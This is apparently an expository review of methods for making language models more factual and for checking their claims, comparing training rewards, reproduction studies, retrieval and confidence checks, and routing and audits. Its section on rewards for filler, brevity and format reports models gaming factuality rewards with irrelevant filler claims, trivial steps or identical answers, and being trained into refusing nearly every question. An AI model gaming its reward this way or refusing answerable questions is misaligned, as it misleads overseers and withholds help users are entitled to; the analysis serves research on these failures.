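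Nobody made the same human check for FactTune-MC. Its automatic results are more independent than those of FactTune-FS, however, because its training didn't use FActScore's verifier. Llama 2's rise from 70.1 to 84.6 percent is therefore good evidence that training on confidence can lead a model to make fewer false claims about well-known people. Some of FactTune-FS's five-point lead could come from training on the same score used to test it. FactTune-MC was also at a disadvantage because its confidence scores came from Llama 1 even when the model being trained was Llama 2.

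### Training on facts the model doesn't know

A developer could also produce factual training texts by letting a model look things up. Lin, Gao and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME* (2024). Access to retrieved documents raised the FActScore of the model's biographies from 39.1 to 55.4 percent. But when they trained the model to prefer these biographies to its own, its FActScore without retrieval fell to 23.5 percent, and errors rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography. Training it instead on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, reduced errors slightly, to 20.7 per biography.

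They attribute this to details in the retrieved texts that the model has never learned. The model learns to write details of that kind and invents them when it knows none. If they are right, human-written descriptions of tables are also risky training material, because the model may not know the facts people add.

FLAME, the resulting method, first sorts instructions by whether they require factual answers. For those that do, it fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers and adds preference pairs ranked by factuality to the usual pairs ranked by helpfulness. Compared with ordinary training, FLAME raised the FActScore of Llama 2 70B's biographies from 42.3 to 47.9 percent, and on general requests a judge preferred its answers 51.2 percent of the time. When Lin and colleagues used only the factuality pairs, without FLAME's changes to fine-tuning, the judge preferred the answers 40.8 percent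 of the time.

### Rewarding refusals and verified facts

FactTune and FLAME use pairs made before DPO training begins. In reinforcement learning, a program scores new texts throughout training. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, applied this to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reward has three parts:

- **Format:** 1 for the required layout and −1 otherwise.
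- **Answer:** 2 if it is correct, 1 if the model declines to answer and −1 if it is wrong.
- **Facts:** the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave wrong answers to 78.0 percent before training and 57.7 percent afterward. The drop came from more refusals, which rose from 20.3 to 40.7 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at 1.7 percent, or five questions.

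The outside knowledge seems to have contributed little to reducing wrong answers. With only the format reward, 74.0 percent of answers were wrong. Adding the reward for supported facts raised this to 80.7 percent, while adding the reward for answers instead lowered it to 60.7 percent. All three together gave 57.7 percent, and changing the reward for refusals from 1 to −1 raised that to 78.7 percent. Refusals matter so much because of how the rewards compare. If an answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so declining, which has a reward of 1, is better whenever p is below two thirds.

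Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used Wikipedia before reinforcement learning but not during it. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They put the supported claims into a checklist for that question, with about 11 items on average. They also trained a second model on the supported and refuted claims to score the truth of any claim without retrieval. The reward combines this truth score with how much of the checklist a text covers and how accurately it does so.

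Like CURE's confidence scores, the truth score needs outside evidence only for its training labels. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it classified 83.5 percent of test claims correctly. The original model, with a few examples in its prompt, reached 81.0 percent, so it evidently already contained most of the necessary knowledge. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

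The table compares rewards for that model. LongWiki tests long answers based on Wikipedia, and its recall depends only on the number of supported claims. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on another test, LongFact.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
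| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.473 | 0.532 | 54.7% |
| P(True) | 52.0% | 0.567 | 0.498 | 8.6% |
| Truth score alone | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Truth score and checklist | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Every reward based on truth alone raised precision and lowered recall on LongWiki, because leaving out a doubtful claim improves the average. The checklist reversed the drop in recall by also rewarding the facts a text includes. As in the earlier test by Tian and colleagues, though, training and evaluation overlapped. The same verifier and the same copy of Wikipedia produced both the training labels and the FActScore results, so the trained models may have learned some of the verifier's mistakes.

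### Five methods on one benchmark

Each of these papers used its own models, tests and judges. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods and then compared them under the same conditions in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* The five were FLAME, KnowRL, FactAlign, FAITH and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which they call FactGRPO. FactAlign trains on texts and sentences labeled good or bad. FAITH adds an estimate of whether the model knows the answer to the prompt. The study did not include FactTune or the checklist method.

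None of the five fully reproduced its published results. FLAME improved factuality by 2.6 points instead of 5.6, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.7 percent of the time. The researchers had to replace reward models that the original team hadn't released, which may explain part of the difference. The SimpleQA score of KnowRL's released model rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, as published, but that score leaves out refusals. The model declined 93 percent of the 500 questions, up from 10 percent, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

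To compare the five methods on the same test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each one. VeriScore checked the claims in 490 biographies against web search results, and a language model judged which claims were relevant. The table gives averages per biography. The F1 score counts only relevant claims and requires 20 supported ones for full recall.

| Method | Claims | Supported | Supported and relevant | Precision, all claims | F1, relevant claims |
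|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.351 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 0.338 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 0.343 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.036 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant across four tests: this one, a set of general factual requests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain is no longer significant if full recall requires 23 claims instead of 20. FAITH's precision after the relevance filter also rose, but its biographies contained less than one claim on average. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6 percent to 23.1 percent for FactGRPO and 17.0 percent for FAITH.

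These results show that the published gains are fragile, but they don't show that the methods fail at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of its original steps, and its reward hardly changed, so its weak result is little evidence about the full method. VeriScore also labeled some true claims "unsupported". Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of its "supported" labels but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones.

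### Rewards for filler, brevity and format

FactGRPO's reward shows how easily a formula can favor the wrong text. If a text has T claims, of which S are supported,

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ₁ × log(1 + S) + λ₂ × J

J is 1 if a judge prefers the text to an answer from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much detail and relevance count. If a biography has ten relevant claims and six are supported, its first term is 6/11, or 0.55. For a text with 13 true claims about something else, the first term is 13/14, or 0.93.

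This happened with the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and the answer's first term was 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple, and the first term was 0.84. Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements "filler claims". Both examples came from a run without the relevance term, but restoring that term made no measurable difference because it was worth at most 0.1.

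They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their figures show that filler raises the reward, but not that training produced much more of it. The original model wrote 1.4 filler claims per biography, and the FactGRPO model wrote 1.1. On general requests, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. The relevance judge was also too strict, because annotators agreed with only 55 percent of its "irrelevant" labels.

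In FAITH, by contrast, the average biography shrank from 274 words to three after fine-tuning on short reference answers, and stayed at three after reinforcement learning. The brevity therefore more likely came from the training examples than from the reward, although the reward did not correct it and could be given for an incomplete answer.

In four runs that used the released settings or skipped an initial round of fine-tuning, KnowRL's reward for refusals trained the model to decline at least 97 percent of questions. On open-ended requests, the model never produced the required layout and the program couldn't find matching Wikipedia pages, so only the verdict on the answer distinguished one text from another.

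The same problems arise in mathematics when a reward averages over the steps of a solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise the share of correct steps. Under a different formula, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored 1/1.

### Why a useful check can be a bad target

A check's accuracy depends on the texts it judges, and training changes those texts. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. A verifier accepts all 60 and rejects all but two of the 40 false ones, so it is 98 percent accurate. The two false claims it accepts are vague statements, such as "She won several awards." A vague false claim earns as much reward as a true one and requires no knowledge, so training favors it. If the model replaces 28 of its rejected claims with vague false ones, the verifier accepts 90 claims instead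 of 62, but still only 60 are true. Its accuracy has fallen to 70 percent, although the verifier hasn't changed.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76 to 82 percent of verdicts. When it supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and leveled off. A stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent of verdicts, reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used artificial tasks in which a program could check exactly whether each reason a model gave was causally relevant. In every run, training with a lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training with the exact check. The model padded its answers with extra reasons, and the padding was not visible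 in the overall F1 score.

Confidence is even easier to exploit when the model being trained supplies the reward, because it can raise its confidence by changing its answers. A common version rewards each sampled answer that matches the majority. If 14 of 20 answers are Warsaw, training pushes the model toward answering Warsaw every time, and it would push just as hard toward Kraków if 14 were Kraków. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is true. At that point every claim has the same confidence, so confidence no longer ranks true claims above false ones.

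*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that accuracy on new problems collapsed just as the agreement reward jumped. After the collapse, the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this in a small Qwen model trained on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It answered 0 to other questions too, and received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

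Encouraging a model to try more varied answers only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it preserves the order of their probabilities. The correct answer, "Warsaw", can therefore stay among the samples without ever overtaking a more common wrong answer.

Majority rewards can still work even when some majority answers are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the errors in a batch of questions have something in common. Wrong votes on unrelated questions may push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, but the effect of a habit that is rewarded on every question, such as answering 0 or adding filler, would not.

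FactTune-MC avoided the collapse because its confidence scores came from a fixed copy of Llama 1 and its preference pairs did not change during training. The model therefore couldn't raise its scores by making its own answers more uniform. It could still learn to prefer shorter texts and familiar subjects, so a developer who uses a fixed scorer also needs to count the correct and relevant claims that remain. The evaluation should use a verifier that was not used in training, since the training score can keep rising after the texts have stopped improving.

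## Comparing and combining the two checks

Few studies test a reference-based and a reference-free check on the same claims. Standard fact-checking datasets contain statements with no record of a model generating them, so a program can't measure that model's confidence. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* by having models write new answers during the test.

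### Both checks on the same answers

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answered short factual questions from five public datasets, which the researchers divided into six test sets. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Four students reviewed 1,602 labels and agreed with 97 percent of the "wrong" ones and 99 percent of the "right" ones.

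Thirteen methods then scored the answers from internal signals such as token probabilities, activations or agreement among samples. Four others searched Wikipedia by keyword and checked each answer against the results, without access to the reference answers. Five hybrids each combined an internal method with a search method. The table gives the AUROC of the best method in each group.

| Test set | Llama: internal | Llama: retrieval | Llama: hybrid | Qwen: internal | Qwen: retrieval | Qwen: hybrid |
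|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, linked facts | 0.699 | 0.649 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.590 | 0.724 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparisons | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.818 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.799 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.823 |
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.822 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
| PopQA | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.736 | 0.825 | 0.745 | 0.812 | 0.860 |

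Without the hybrids, internal signals led on four of the six test sets for Llama and on three for Qwen. This comparison slightly favors them, because the best of 13 methods is more likely to score well than the best of four. The best internal method also varied. The classifier MIND was the best for Llama on PopQA, scoring 0.804, but it scored 0.556 on the same questions for Qwen.

Some internal scores were worse than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. On Llama's answers to PopQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.288 and semantic entropy 0.314. Semantic entropy averaged 0.49 over all 12 columns of results, compared with 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. A gap that large may come from the implementation as well as the method. One retrieval method and three of the hybrids also fell just below 0.5 on Qwen's answers about linked facts.

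### How far the errors overlap

Combining two checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Let u be the number of answers that only method A judges correctly, v the number that only method B does, w the number that both get wrong, and N the total. Su and colleagues used three measures:

disagreement = (u + v) / N

possible gain = (1 − w/N) − (accuracy of the better method)

correction rate = ½ × [u / (u + w) + v / (v + w)]

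The possible gain is how much accuracy would rise, compared with using one method alone, if an editor always knew which of the two methods to believe. The correction rate is how often one method is right when the other is wrong. Suppose each method is right on 70 of 100 answers, and both are right on 50. Then each method alone is right on 20 answers (u and v), and both are wrong on 10 (w). The disagreement is therefore 0.40, the possible gain is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and the correction rate is 20/30, or 67 percent.

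| Pairs of methods | Disagreement | Possible gain | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two internal | 0.315 | 0.118 | 50% |
| Two retrieval-based | 0.379 | 0.102 | 50% |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 63% |

When two methods' errors are unrelated, each method is as accurate on the claims the other gets wrong as it is in general. The figures in the last row imply an average accuracy of roughly two thirds, so a correction rate of 63 percent is close to what unrelated errors would produce. Confidence is therefore about as reliable on the claims where retrieval fails as it is elsewhere. That makes it more useful as a second check than another retrieval method that repeats many of the first one's mistakes.

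### Missing evidence and varied phrasing

When the search found no relevant passage, the verifier could reject a true answer or accept a false one. A model was asked who plays Cindy Lou Who in the film about the Grinch and correctly named Taylor Momsen, but the verifier had no passage about her and labeled the answer false. In another case, the model credited the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton, and the verifier accepted the answer, although Barry De Vorzon wrote the theme. Both verdicts became correct when the search found the right passage.

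Adding the model's answer to the search query often helps. It improved AUROC in 9 of the 12 columns for the language model verifier, but in only 6 for the smaller trained classifier. An editor checking added claims can use the claim as the query.

Internal signals raised false alarms when there were many ways to phrase a correct answer. A model correctly said that the Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, then described how Dave Grohl started the band. Its uncertainty about the wording made the answer look doubtful. The same happened with a correct answer about the director of *Stagecoach*. The short statement that the United States has 50 states passed easily.

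### Whether hybrids always win

Four of the hybrids average two scores, one from each kind of method. The fifth is a pipeline that accepts the verifier's verdict if the evidence supports or contradicts the answer, and uses token entropy if the verifier finds too little evidence. In the earlier example of a knowledge base with 70 percent coverage, the pipeline would use confidence to rank the 30 undecided claims.

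In Su and colleagues' results, the best hybrid beat every individual method in 10 of 12 columns, although they write that hybrids "consistently" outperform all of them. In the other two columns, P(True) won on Qwen's comparisons from 2WikiMultihopQA, and an uncertainty score called EUBHD won on Qwen's PopQA answers. One of the hybrids' ten wins was by only 0.003. Of those ten, averaging a language model verifier with token entropy won four, the pipeline won three, and the other hybrids won one each.

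A developer has to choose one method in advance, so the average over all 12 columns is a better guide. The pipeline averaged 0.758. Its two components averaged 0.651 (the verifier) and 0.688 (token entropy) when used alone, and no other single method averaged more than 0.690. This is good evidence that combining the checks helps on questions of this kind, even though the pipeline beat all the single methods in only seven columns.

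The test still differs from checking claims added to a description of a table. The answers were short, the models were small, and the search matched keywords in an old copy of Wikipedia. Better retrieval would help the verifiers, and a stronger model's confidence might be more useful, so either check could improve relative to the other.

### A second comparison, on separate claims

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested individual claims without the questions or texts they were taken from, which is closer to an editor's situation. They used three small models and nine datasets, with claims that came from people, models and simple templates. The table gives the average AUROC.

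| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Small model's stated score, with five Google results | 0.775 |
| Small model's stated score, without search | 0.720 |
| INTRA, a classifier on activations from the middle layers | 0.733 |
| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.688 |
| Perplexity | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1's stated score, without search | 0.840 |

Search results raised the same models' AUROC by 0.055. INTRA came close to that in about a twentieth of the computing time, but it needed labeled claims for training. The larger GPT-4.1 did better without search than the small models did with Google, so an editor with a limited budget may gain more from using a stronger model than from adding search to a weak one.

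The averages, however, don't show that wording probability and perplexity failed on the rarest people and things in PopQA. Wording probability worked better for better-known subjects. When asked for a stated score in languages other than English, models refused or failed to give a usable one for up to 58 percent of claims.

### Searching only for doubtful claims

An editor can also use confidence to decide which claims to search for. Claims above a threshold t pass without a search, and the rest go to the reference-based check. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes such a threshold with two numbers. If N_t of N claims score at least t,

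coverage(t) = N_t / N, risk(t) = (errors among those N_t claims) / N_t

Coverage here means the share of claims that the system decides by confidence, not the share that a knowledge base contains.

Suppose an editor has 1,000 added claims and 600 pass the confidence check. If 5 percent of those 600 are false, routing saves 600 searches but lets 30 false claims into the text without a search. The coverage is 0.6 and the risk is 0.05.

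The real loss is smaller, because a search would have missed some of the 30. If it catches 64 percent of false claims, which is EAVer's rate for unsupported claims in its human-labeled test, it would have caught 19 of them. A search can also wrongly reject true claims. If it does so 5 percent of the time, searching for all 600 would have deleted about 28 of the 570 true ones. Let e be the share of false claims among those that pass, r the share of false claims that a search catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. With a as the cost of losing a true claim, b as the cost of publishing a false one and s as the cost of a search, searching for the confident claims is worthwhile only if

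b × e × r > a × (1 − e) × f + s

In the example, even a free search is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 1.5 times as much harm as losing a true one.

A risk of 5 percent is optimistic for a weak model. When Phalod kept the 80 percent of Qwen-7B's answers with the highest P(True), 27 percent of the kept answers on school science and 40 percent of those on common misconceptions were wrong.

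### Does confidence choose the right claims?

A router should at least beat a program that searches for the same number of claims chosen at random. Its advantage is

gain over random = (share searched) × (average benefit of searching for the chosen claims − average benefit for all claims)

The benefit of a search is 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Low confidence therefore justifies a search only if searching helps with the claims the model is unsure of.

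Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, ran this comparison for question answering in seven combinations of dataset, model and search method. With a budget averaging half a passage per question, routing by confidence beat the best simple policy in all seven, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With one passage or more per question, substantial gains remained only where search often turned the model's right answers wrong. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, for example, adding five passages from a large Wikipedia index corrected 14.7 percent of the answers but turned 13.2 percent from right to wrong. Qwen3 32B was more accurate on these questions without search (68.2 percent) than with five passages (61.6 percent).

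Routing needs only a good ranking, because an engineer can choose the threshold from a test sample. When Dong and colleagues calibrated the scores, none of the routing decisions they checked changed. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) also reports that routing by stated confidence beat random routing, although the confidence was poorly calibrated.

Computing the confidence score also takes time. In these experiments, the model first had to answer every question from memory, which took nearly as long as answering with one passage. For routing to be faster than retrieving one passage for every question, 73 to 96 percent of questions had to skip the search, depending on the setting. In the example with 1,000 claims, 60 percent skip the search, so routing saves time only if scoring a claim takes less than 60 percent as long as checking it. Using token probabilities saved during writing easily meets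 that condition, but generating 20 repeated answers may not.

### Three routers

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, route claims by two scores. Certainty is the gap between the model's probabilities for the verdicts "true" and "false". For consistency, the model writes explanations assuming first that the claim is true and then that it is false, and an inference model estimates how strongly they conflict:

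certainty = |p(true) − p(false)|, consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

A model that knows the capital of Australia names Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations agree. If the two most probable words mean the same verdict, certainty is set to 1. The two scores lead to four different actions.

| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | answer from memory |
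| high | low | search for the point on which the explanations conflict |
| low | high | have the model identify the missing information, then search for it |
| low | low | run repeated searches |

With GPT-4o, this router had higher F1 scores than four other fact-checking systems for both true and false claims on all three datasets. On HoVER, whose claims each combine several facts, it scored 0.76 for false claims, compared with 0.68 for the best alternative. With GPT-4o-mini, it led in four of six comparisons. Two of the datasets had fewer than 200 claims, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many searches the router saved.

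The combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but consistency alone was better calibrated than the combined score in nine of them. Consistency is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because two vague explanations also don't contradict each other. A model that has firmly learned a misconception could score high on both stated confidence and consistency, and so answer without a search.

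In *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), the second stage uses another language model instead of a knowledge base. The first model answers a question ten times. If the answers agree closely, the program accepts the original answer, and if they differ widely, it flags the original answer. Only for cases in between does the second model also answer the question, and the program compares the two models' answers. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the program kept 95 percent of the maximum gain in AUROC while skipping 13.5 to 28 percent of the calls to that model, a modest reduction. For an editor, flagging every answer with wide disagreement is also risky, because it would delete true claims about obscure subjects without looking for evidence.

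Zheng and colleagues also tested EAVer without its rule of skipping the search for high-confidence claims. On the human-labeled test, searches per text rose from 4.1 to 7.7, but macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result, in which a search agent's accuracy stopped rising after about three searches.

But EAVer's confidence levels did not match its accuracy. On a second test set, its final verdicts were right for 85 percent of high-confidence claims, 67 percent of medium-confidence ones and 80 percent of low-confidence ones. Searches for obscure names often led to precise evidence, while searches on familiar subjects were broad and led to misleading pages. Since about 15 percent of the verdicts on high-confidence claims were wrong, an editor can't assume that the risk above a threshold is as low as 5 percent.

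### Auditing the confident claims

The editor can estimate that risk by checking a random sample of the claims that passed. If k of n audited claims are false and M claims passed in total,

estimated errors = M × k / n

If the editor checks 100 of the 600 confident claims and finds five false ones, the estimate for all 600 is 30 errors, but with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 13 to 67. If the editor checks 100 claims from each of four similar batches and finds 20 errors in all, the range narrows to between 20 and 46 per batch. Even if the editor finds no errors among 100 claims, the batch may contain some, since at a false rate of 3 percent about one sample in 20 would have no errors.

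The sample has to be random. If the editor audits only the least confident of the 600, the estimate will probably be too high, and the audit will miss the misconceptions with the highest model confidence. The auditor should be a person, or at least a better verifier than the one in the router. If the auditor recognizes only 64 percent of false claims, five detected errors imply about eight real ones, and the estimate rises from 30 to 47.

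In the example, the audit uses 100 of the 600 saved searches. The editor can then raise the threshold if the estimated loss is too high. Auditing birthplaces, current offices and suggested reasons separately helps, because the average error rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of claim is high. The editor also has to repeat the audit after fine-tuning, which can change what a score means.

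### Leaving a claim undecided

Some claims remain doubtful after a search. In selective fact-checking, the system can label such claims "uncertain" instead of choosing between true and false. Its selective accuracy is the share of its true-or-false verdicts that are correct.

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a GPT-5.4 system that could search the web and academic papers, run code, and leave claims undecided. It decided 89 of 95 claims (93.7 percent coverage) and was right on 97.8 percent of those (its selective accuracy). A simpler system in the same study, which used only web search and had to decide every claim, was right 97.9 percent of the time. Each system made two errors, but the selective one also left six claims undecided. GPT-5.4 without any tools made only three errors, so the claims were probably too easy to show whether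 abstention helps.

Five of the six undecided claims had only ordinary web pages, news or forums as evidence, but most of the decided claims relied on such pages too, so this is only slight evidence of caution about weak sources. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient.

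Abstention also leaves claims undecided, so it is useful only if a person or a better system then checks them, or if the text can present them as uncertain.

### Which check for which claim

The table compares the two checks with a router that uses both. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) identifies the same basic weaknesses: the knowledge base check depends on retrieval, and the confidence check can miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

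| | Reference-based check | Reference-free check | Confidence first, search if doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | claims with accessible evidence | any claim, but with weak scores for obscure subjects | any claim, with evidence only for some |
| Cost | a search and a verifier call, sometimes several | from almost nothing to about 20 model calls | a score for every claim, plus searches and audits |
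| Freshness | as current as the database or web page | ends with the model's training data | confident claims may be out of date |
| Access needed | a database or search tool | text, token probabilities or activations, depending on the method | both |
| Explanation for the user | a passage or entry to read | a number | a passage for searched claims, a number for the rest |
| Typical error | rejects a true claim that the evidence omits, or accepts a false one on weak evidence | accepts a misconception the model has learned | never looks up a confident false claim |

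For birthplaces, dates and awards, a knowledge base is the better check, because the editor can read the entry and cite it. If there are too many claims to search for, the editor can start with confidence scores for claims about well-known people, with regular audits. The editor should always search for claims about obscure people, because confidence scores fail there. If the search finds nothing, a high confidence score is a poor reason to publish the claim.

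Facts that change, such as who manages a football club, need a live search however confident the model is. So do claims about health and other subjects with many popular misconceptions. Checking private facts, such as a patient's medication, still requires private records.

General reasons, such as a dislike of aggressive play, are the hardest to check. Published studies can support some of them, and P(True) may help an editor decide which to examine first, but someone who knows the subject has to make the final decision. If the reason is supposed to explain a statistical model's prediction, the editor should first compare it with the table of contributions.
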